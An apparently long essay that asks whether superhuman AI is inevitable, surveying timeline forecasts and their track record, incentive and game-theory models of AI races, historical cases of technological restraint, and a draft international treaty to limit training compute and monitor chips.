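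These methods are less independent than they look, because they mostly start from recent progress at one or two companies. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A value near the bottom of that range would make the forecast much less urgent. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

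The group's forecasts have also moved a great deal within a year. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the group's researchers judged progress to be at about two-thirds of the pace in *AI 2027* and moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. By April they were moving back toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported forecasts that were only slightly shorter. The November jump followed. Changing a forecast on new evidence is good practice, but swings of this size suggest that the next one could also be large, in either direction.

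Other forecasters also shortened their timelines in the autumn. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, a forecasting group, brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. Hassabis, who in December 2025 thought AGI could be five to ten years away, now expects it in two or three years. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, including the highest levels of creativity.

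Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, has forecast "minimal AGI", a much easier goal than superhuman AI. He defines it as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gave it a 50% chance by 2028 and expected "full AGI", which covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with the 50% and thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Digg's *Shane Legg gives ‘Minimal AGI’ before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that he raised the figure to a provisional 65% on 25 November. Superhuman AI would come between his two stages, since it has to match the people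 who are good at each task, not only the typical person.

Some researchers expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that a burst of self-accelerating progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. In mid-2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus ruled out AGI this decade, for the reasons Hassabis gave at Davos.

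Large panels give later dates still. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That is close to superhuman AI as defined here. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, they expect it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

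These dates leave out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. Accounting for that lowers the overall chance to about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so it passes 50% in roughly the late 2050s. The experts answered before the year's most famous mathematical results.

AI Impacts published the most recent round of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio summarises the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. About 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

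The same survey shows how much the wording of a question matters. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2098, which is 56 years later. The gap is hard to explain, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes the same problem in earlier surveys and warns that those surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

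Researchers disagree even about whether AGI already exists. In October 2026, the website Cybernews surveyed 103 of them. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 22% said it does, while 52% said that reaching it needs a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but this disagreement helps explain why forecast dates are so far apart.

### How accurate were earlier forecasts?

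Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

Todd's forecasts were among the bolder ones. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, so the 94% reached in September 2026 came more than three years early. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. He gives two main reasons for his mistakes. He was unsure whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one.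 He also misjudged how scores rise. When progress is steady, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

Forecasts of other quantities were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it reached $100 billion by July. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the median expert predicted that the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. Mythos came within about 20 minutes of that before the survey closed.

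Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help to, by 2040. Tao had guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

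That 10% was not necessarily a bad forecast, because about one in ten of the events to which a good forecaster gives 10% should happen. So many of the forecasters' misses were in the same direction, however, that this does count against them. The misses are not fully independent evidence, since most of them share one cause, faster progress than expected.

The 2054 date is also a reason to distrust the survey's other answers. The same researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better than people by 2042. "Every task" includes mathematics, so they seem to have expected machines to surpass people at everything 12 years before machines solved a famous mathematical problem. The two dates are inconsistent, and the 2054 date has proved wrong.

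This record suggests that the panels' dates of around 2050 are too late, but not by how much. Most of the misses concern test scores, mathematics and revenue, which are easier to measure than the ability to do a whole job. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 was probably too high. Overall, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the boldest well-known scenario.

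### Multiplying ten steps

Some forecasters break the question into steps and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimating each step on the assumption that the ones before it had succeeded. By "transformative AGI" they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They wrote the paper for a contest run by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders both thought AGI would probably arrive eventually, and Sanders was working at OpenAI at the time.

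| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| A massive increase in chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
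| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

Nobody has fully completed any of the first five steps, but much of the reasoning behind the first three is now out of date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that no one knew how to create the necessary algorithms. They also argued that people learn many skills through years of feedback, one attempt after another, and that AI would need new ways to do this quickly. Developers now train models on huge numbers of practice problems at once, which has worked very well for mathematics and programming. It has not yet produced a model that keeps learning on the job, one of the gaps Hassabis listed.

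The 16% for running costs lowered the result the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from an estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. A leading AI chip of 2023 performed about 10¹⁵, so one artificial worker would have needed at least 100,000 chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were very uncertain about this figure and allowed for an error of a factor of 10,000 in either direction, which put the low end at about ten chips. For many kinds of mental work, the low end now looks much closer to the truth, since companies could not offer language models to millions of people if each conversation took anywhere near 100,000 chips.

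Robots are still an open question, and so are the five kinds of derailment, which could happen at any time before 2043. The step about chips and power is partly resolved. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that anyone would make the enormous investments if the return was uncertain, and $100 billion in annual revenue makes it less uncertain. If the first three steps were certain and the other seven kept their original values, the product would be 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 10%, which is 26 times the original answer but still fairly low.

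Long chains of probabilities tend to give low results, whatever the subject. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give a combined chance of 11% (0.8¹⁰). Ten steps at 90% give 35%, and even odds require about 93% per step. Being slightly too cautious at every step therefore produces a very large error in the result. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they name two mistakes to look out for.

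One mistake is to leave out alternative routes. In a chain, every step is necessary, but a shortage of chips might matter little if better algorithms needed fewer of them. The other is to estimate the probability of each step as if the earlier ones had not happened. If AI already learns faster than people, investors have more reason to pay for factories and AI can help design the chips, so later steps should be more likely than they look today. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believe they avoided both mistakes. They did assume that factories and power plants would be built much faster than at present, and they raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation. But they also doubted that AI would speed up hardware much, and that judgement looks less secure now that AI is accelerating research.

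Their definition also makes the result lower than it would be for superhuman AI. It requires robots, a massive increase in chip production and a cost of no more than $25 an hour, but a group of systems could match people at virtually all mental tasks without meeting any of these conditions. Removing those three steps and keeping every other number raises the combined probability from 0.4% to about 9%.

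### What the forecasts assume about people's choices

Two of the ten steps in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate concern decisions to slow down. They gave regulation a 30% chance of derailing transformative AGI before 2043, and AI itself a 10% chance of delaying it, perhaps by advising people to wait.

Several other forecasts set such decisions aside. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they call for such a slowdown because they think companies are not on track to make the system safe. AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave its dates on the condition that science continues undisrupted. These forecasts cover only the case where people decide to carry on. Even 99% confidence in one of them would not show that superhuman AI is inevitable, because that would mean it gets built whatever people decide, even if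 they ban it.

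## If it can be built, does it follow that it will be?

The usual reason for expecting people to build superhuman AI, if they can, is money. AI Impacts makes that case in the last three steps of its argument. Step eight is that superhuman AI would be worth a great deal because it could do most human work better or more cheaply. Unless it were barely better than people, its value should be at least on the scale of the world's labour market.

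Step nine is that this value gives somebody a reason to build it. That does not follow automatically. A lighthouse helps every passing ship, but its owner has trouble charging them, so a coast may badly need a lighthouse that no private company wants to build. AI Impacts expects AI companies to have less trouble, because software companies usually keep a substantial part of the value their software creates. Step ten concludes that people will probably build superhuman AI, since they can and have a strong incentive.

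Step nine is the one that AI Impacts calls uncertain, and some simple notation shows why. Let *V* be the yearly value of superhuman AI, *s* the share its maker keeps, *C* the yearly cost of making and running it, and *L* the cost of any legal or social penalties. The maker gains if

*sV* > *C* + *L*.

If the world's wages total about $50 trillion a year, a company that kept 1% of that would take in $500 billion, so ordinary costs are unlikely to remove the incentive. But *s* could be very small if several companies sold equally good systems and competed on price. And *L* has no upper limit, because governments can close a company or jail its managers.

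The incentive is therefore a good reason to think that companies will build superhuman AI if governments let them, but a weaker reason to think that governments will allow it. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), points out that governments do not exist to maximise profit. They want economic growth, but they also care about employment and social stability, which superhuman AI could threaten.

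Fernando Borretti makes a different objection in *On Inevitability*. He argues that superintelligence would make the economy grow explosively but people would lose control of it and get none of the benefit. If every potential builder believed this, they would all expect *s* to be zero and have no commercial reason to build. But an executive who expects to keep control still has that reason, so Borretti's objection can affect the outcome only by persuading the people who decide whether to build.

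### Does everything possible get made?

Some people in the industry think that technology advances regardless of what anyone wants. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the reporter Cade Metz in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible". According to Metz's profile of Altman, which NZ Herald (2023) reprinted from The New York Times, he was paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American project to build the atomic bomb. The profile also reports that OpenAI's contracts with investors let its board shut the technology down at any time. Altman could consistently believe both that OpenAI might stop and that AI would arrive anyway, but he would need a reason to think others would continue.

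Taken literally, the slogan is false. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of a machine that spreads caviar on roads, which could be built but which nobody has any reason to make. Even very useful inventions can go undeveloped for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Lovely gives the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The computing power needed to train it had existed for more than a decade, but nobody knew that training such a model was worthwhile.

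Penicillin and GPT-2 did both arrive eventually, however, which fits a more careful version of Altman's idea. Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively stop. On this view, funding decisions can change the order in which capabilities arrive, but not the final list. Even if everyone neglects a line of research, general progress in instruments and understanding will eventually make it so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

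The conjecture could be false in two ways. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to develop. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though science continued. A permanent worldwide ban on superhuman AI would be an example of the second, so anyone who accepts the conjecture has to expect such a ban to fail eventually.

If superhuman AI can be built, it might eventually be built even under a ban, because the cost of training it could keep falling. Suppose that training a superhuman system costs $100 billion when governments ban it, and that better chips and methods, developed for permitted uses, halve the cost every two years. After 20 years it would cost about $100 million, and many more organisations could afford to break the ban. Governments could respond by restricting chips and research more tightly, but they would have to keep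 doing so indefinitely.

Even so, the conjecture does not support the claim that superhuman AI is inevitable in any period that matters to people now. It has no date, so a two-century ban would be consistent with it. Bostrom also notes that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it. And whether development ceases, as the proviso allows, is partly a matter of choice, though stopping all of science would be far more drastic than stopping one kind of AI.

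Other arguments for inevitability appeal to history or physics. Lovely describes a movement called effective accelerationism, whose members derive the inevitability of AGI from the second law of thermodynamics. But that law is equally consistent with people banning AGI and with people building it. Borretti points out that the historical trends people cite as evidence that humanity is destined to build superintelligence would equally support other futures, such as one where people copy their own minds into computers. These futures are incompatible, so the trends cannot make all of them inevitable.

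### "If we don't, someone else will"

The most persuasive argument that superhuman AI will be built is about competition. Katja Grace described it in Time in 2023: if a careful laboratory pauses, a more reckless one, perhaps in China, might control the future. Someone who wishes that nobody would build superhuman AI could still accept this argument and decide to build it first.

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, makes the argument easier to examine. Suppose two players, A and B, which could be companies or countries, can each hold back or race. In the table below, the first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for A and the second is how good for B.

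| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by both holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would not help, because each player would gain by breaking it. Racing gains a player 1 point whatever the other does, so any reliable penalty for racing above 1 point would make holding back the better choice.

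Now suppose racing is dangerous, because a player who hurries might build something it cannot control. A player who races alone still beats its rival, but its expected payoff is 2 instead of 4.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B races, A should still race, but if B holds back, A should too, since a payoff of 3 is better than 2. Mutual restraint is now stable because neither player gains by breaking it alone, and mutual racing is stable for the same reason. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, and any of them might leave to chase a hare.

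The outcome depends on how much the players trust each other. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. A can then expect 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing, so holding back is better if *p* is more than 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, A can expect 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, from racing, which is more than 3*p* even if A is certain that B will hold back.

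More generally, if a lone racer's expected payoff is *x*, holding back is better when *x* is below 3 and *p* is above 1/(4 − *x*). A has to be more than two-thirds sure that B will hold back if *x* = 2.5, but only more than one-third sure if *x* = 1. The more dangerous racing looks, the less the players need to trust each other. People who disagree about whether the race can stop may therefore agree on the game theory but disagree about *x*, which depends on how dangerous racing is, or about *p*, which depends on what the other side will do.

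Grace adds the danger to the game. In her version, a player loses 1 by building, and one who builds alone takes 10 from the other. If anyone builds, there is also some chance of a disaster, in which case nobody takes anything and everybody loses 10. With a 50% chance of disaster, a player who builds alone can expect to lose 1 overall, so each player does best by doing whatever the other does.

With the same numbers but a chance of disaster *q*, a lone builder can expect 9 − 20*q*, which is positive if *q* is below 45%. Below that level, building is best whatever the other player does, as in an ordinary arms race. Between 45% and 90% it is best to copy the other player, and above 90% it is best never to build.

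Grace stresses that she made these numbers up, and the result depends heavily on how bad the disaster is. If the disaster is human extinction, it is surely much worse than losing to a rival. If each player loses 100 in a disaster instead of 10, the lone builder's expected payoff is 9 − 110*q*, and building stops being the best reply to restraint when *q* is about 8% instead of 45%. Grace reported in 2022 that the median AI researcher in a survey put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% to 10%. Two people who accept that estimate could reasonably disagree about whether AI is an arms race if only one of them thinks losing to China would be nearly as bad as extinction.

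A supporter of racing can answer that the rival will build the AI anyway. If so, racing is the best reply in the stag hunt, and also in Grace's game as long as the chance of disaster is at most 90%. The rival might also be less careful or have worse values, so racing could be worth it even for a small chance of a better future. Grace responds that a player can instead work on safety and share the results, which is more useful than racing.

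Grace built a model to test whether a player must race because a rival is racing. In the model, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and uncontrolled AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking the world into a mediocre state. Work on safety helps the rival half as much as it helps the player who does it. The player's best strategy is to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because this takes the rival halfway to a safe system. Grace says the model probably isn't very good, and it assumes that the rival will use safety research it did not do itself. Still, it shows that a rival's decision to race doesn't by itself mean that we must race too.

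Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, adds that the fact that people are racing is poor evidence that racing is in their interest. Cities might compete to drag large wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and the competition would not make it wise to bring in the biggest horse. This distinction matters when a company uses the race to justify imposing risks on other people. It is less reassuring about what will happen, because people act on what they believe they stand to gain, and they will race if they wrongly believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

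*On Inevitability* gives two reasons to think players could avoid this. One is that if people in the West can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, people in China can too, and neither government wants to destroy its own country. This is right, but it helps only if both governments become convinced of the danger and each knows the other is convinced.

Borretti's other reason is that there are few players. By his count there are in effect two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, and they have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. Only the United States and China are in the race. His count of companies is low if it leaves out Google, but the number of players does matter. Suppose restraint fails if even one player races, and each rival has an independent 90% chance of holding back. Restraint then has a 90% chance of holding with one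 rival but only a 48% chance (0.9⁷) with seven, which is too low for holding back to be the better choice in the stag hunt.

### Technologies that people held back

Tempting technologies don't always arrive. Lovely and Grace both list several that people refused. AI Impacts collects others in *Incentivized technologies not pursued* and has investigated three in detail: nuclear power, geoengineering and a type of vaccine trial. A case is a good precedent for superhuman AI only if somebody who could have pursued the technology had a strong incentive to do so, and the restraint lasted.

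Human cloning is the best example of restraint. Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first clone of an adult mammal, in 1996, and there is still no confirmed case of anyone cloning a person. According to The Guardian, human cloning has been technically possible for over a decade. Laws in many countries and widespread moral disgust have held people back. But the incentive is also weak, because a cloned baby needs as many years of care and education as any other baby, and few people want one enough to pay for it.

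Germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants can inherit, is more tempting, since parents might want healthier children and governments might want more capable citizens. Grace finds it notable that countries have barely pursued it, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement against it. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, and a court in China sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. Rules against germline editing can still work after an occasional violation, because each one affects few people, but a single violation could defeat a ban on superhuman AI. The benefits of editing also take a generation to arrive, whereas an AI company can sell a better model within months.

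Biologists were also cautious about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In the 1970s they stopped certain experiments, agreed on safety rules and then resumed most of the work. The pause succeeded, but its purpose was to make the technology safe enough to use, and companies now use it to make insulin and many other drugs.

Nuclear power is a case where the sums of money were large. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares four countries:

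- **United States.** Local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in 1964. Regulators then made safety rules steadily stricter, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Apart from two reactors in Georgia, the country has completed none that it began after 1978.
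- **Italy.** Voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011.
- **Germany.** The government decided to close its plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the last of them shut in April 2023.
- **France.** The government embraced nuclear power after the oil crisis of 1973, and the country gets about 70% of its electricity from it.

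AI Impacts estimates that the United States gives up tens of billions of dollars a year. For instance, if better rules made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, moving a fifth of the country's electricity from coal to nuclear would save about $16 billion a year (800 million megawatt-hours × $20). It would also prevent thousands or tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution.

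France is a clear counterexample to Borretti's claim that nuclear power is "effectively illegal everywhere". One country's ban did not stop its neighbours from using nuclear power. A national ban was enough for Italian voters, who mainly wanted no reactors in Italy, but it would not be enough for people who fear superhuman AI, since a system built in one country could affect all the others. Restraint on nuclear power has also weakened in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) describes how technology companies there are now among the main backers of a nuclear revival to power data centres.

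Nuclear weapons are a closer match for the rivalry between countries. In the 1960s many analysts expected every country that could build them to do so. Instead, governments abandoned most of the roughly three dozen programmes, and The Guardian credits deliberate diplomacy, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The world's nuclear stockpile is now less than a fifth of its 1986 peak. Countries had a strong incentive to build a bomb, because it could protect them from invasion, though many of those that gave up their programmes had a nuclear-armed ally. This restraint has mostly lasted, but it began after the bomb existed and left several countries with arsenals, so it is a good precedent for stopping a technology's spread but weak evidence that governments can prevent its invention.

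Most countries have also agreed to ban biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly kept researching them. Anyone who hopes to restrain AI by treaty has to consider whether other countries could detect a similar violation.

Geoengineering has the widest gap between cost and benefit. The usual proposal is to spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. A companion study, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Even publishing papers about it was taboo until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, an eminent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo. The number of papers then rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009. Researchers tried twice after 2010 to carry out outdoor experiments,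 but neither had gone ahead by March 2023. Most climate scientists opposed the idea, which made funding scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against each experiment.

The incentive for anyone who could do it was much smaller than those figures suggest. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year, perhaps a thousandth of the benefit to the world. In the notation used for AI companies, *s* is tiny even though *V* is huge.

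Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly, have the same problem. AI Impacts estimates that the lack of them during the COVID-19 pandemic cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. These figures are very rough, and another of its summaries gives only "billions or trillions" of dollars and many thousands of lives. The company that made a vaccine would have received little of the value of preventing these losses. Reviewers also have lopsided incentives, because the public will blame them if a volunteer dies but not if a delay leads to deaths elsewhere. This system of review, which dates from 1974 in the United States, has made challenge trials rare, though researchers ran at least 60 around the world between 1970 and 2018.

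In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts doubts that these cases show strong resistance to temptation, mainly because it is unclear who could have profited. It expects AI to be easier to profit from than nuclear power or geoengineering. It adds that the taboo on geoengineering affected a small field at an early stage, while AI already has a large body of research and many people whose careers are built on it.

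Another difference is whether people had a substitute. Lovely cites the campaign against coal, which helped close more than a third of American coal plants in its first five years despite strong economic reasons to keep burning it. But gas and wind were replacing coal, so the country did not have to give up electricity. Superhuman AI has a partial substitute too, because a ban could still let companies sell today's models and develop specialised systems for medicine or science. The more of the benefits expected from superhuman AI these systems can provide, the easier a ban would be to accept.

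These cases refute the rule that people always build what is possible and valuable. But none of them combines a large private profit, a rivalry between great powers and a need for restraint everywhere at once. Superhuman AI has the first two and, if its critics are right about the danger, the third. Restraint therefore looks possible, but harder than in any case where it has succeeded.

### Can the belief make itself true?

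In the stag hunt, the belief that a race is inevitable can be self-fulfilling. If A thinks that B will probably race, A's best choice is to race. B expects this and races too, which confirms what each expected. If both had expected restraint, both would have held back, and that expectation would have been confirmed instead. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players race whatever they expect, so the belief has no such effect. Whether belief matters therefore depends partly on how dangerous the players think racing is.

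The belief could also work by discouraging opposition. *On Inevitability* argues that it leads executives to conclude that they must build superintelligence first, security officials that they must beat China, and people who work on AI safety that they must make superintelligence go well, so none of them tries to prevent it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a similar position in a January 2026 essay that warned of terrible dangers and urged action against them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as calling the period ahead a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable".

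Several critics think the industry encourages people to see superhuman AI as inevitable because that belief is useful to it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that talk of AGI makes the present path look inevitable and therefore harder to contest. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) objects to the story that superintelligence is bound to come and only its builders can keep everyone safe. Lovely asks why anyone would bother to argue for inevitability if they believed in it. This objection is weak, because people also warn each other about storms they cannot prevent. Even if companies benefit from the belief, it may not change what gets built.

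Predictions that superintelligence is near could also make it less likely, because people who hear them may try harder to stop it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Wang's November 2026 essay led a member of Congress to call for a ban. The essay rejected inevitability but said that superintelligence was arriving. Wang's own case is slight evidence against the theory that belief in inevitability is self-fulfilling, since he rejects that belief and still runs Meta's AI work.

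Better evidence would have to separate the effect of believing that superhuman AI is inevitable from the effect of profit. To test the belief's effect on voters, researchers could tell a random half of a group that superhuman AI is inevitable and the other half that it depends on political choices, then compare their support for a ban. For companies and governments, researchers could use records of decisions to check whether they spent more after learning that a rival was ahead, and whether they slowed down after learning that it was not. If spending followed profits and did not change with news about rivals, the belief probably had little effect.

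The history of the atomic bomb gives mixed evidence on this question. The United States began its project largely because it mistakenly feared that Germany was ahead. Philip Zelikow, a historian quoted in The Guardian, thinks that without the wartime project it is unclear when, "or possibly even if", anyone would have built a bomb. So a false belief about a race seems to have helped produce the weapon. But the project went on after Allied investigators found evidence in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned this, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

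## Could governments and companies stop or delay it now?

The United States and China could probably delay superhuman AI by several years if they agreed to soon. They have not agreed, and none of the statements, pauses and accords described below sets an enforceable limit on how powerful a system a company may train.

Delaying superhuman AI is easier than preventing it permanently, but a delay disproves inevitability only while it lasts. So far, governments and companies have mostly made promises to slow down, which are weaker than binding limits because a company can break them without a penalty. The detailed proposals are for binding limits, but even those are meant to delay superhuman AI.

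### Few companies, high costs and countable chips

Restraint is feasible mainly because training a leading model takes so much money and hardware. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Very few organisations can afford that, and most of the hardware is in two countries. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%.

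A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips for its training, as Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out. Only a few firms can make these chips or the equipment behind them:

- ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes and needs mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.
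- TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that nobody could secretly build a factory for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to hide. Governments could therefore count new chips as they leave the factories, or halt production altogether. But China's chip industry is growing, so the supply may not stay as concentrated as it is now.

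Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 leading chips from its size and electricity use, and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

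### A draft treaty, step by step

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. They have drafted a complete treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt AI progress, possibly for decades, until people know how to build superintelligence safely. The treaty is also meant to stop development before AI can automate AI research, so it would probably prevent superhuman AI too.

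The draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need permission, and anything smaller would not. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, which is a hundred times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low as a precaution, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could train them much further.

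Each country would have 120 days to put every large group of chips into sites it declares to an international body. A group counts as large if it exceeds the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would take about a week to do 10²² operations and two years to do 10²⁴, so a group small enough to be exempt could break the main limit only very slowly.

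American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training in the middle range, in writing and on site. They would check that the code used only methods from an approved list. At all declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity use and repeat some of the computations to confirm that the chips were running old models and not training new ones. If they could not confirm this, the chips would have to be switched off.

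The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. Such monitoring may be feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A council could then order extra monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

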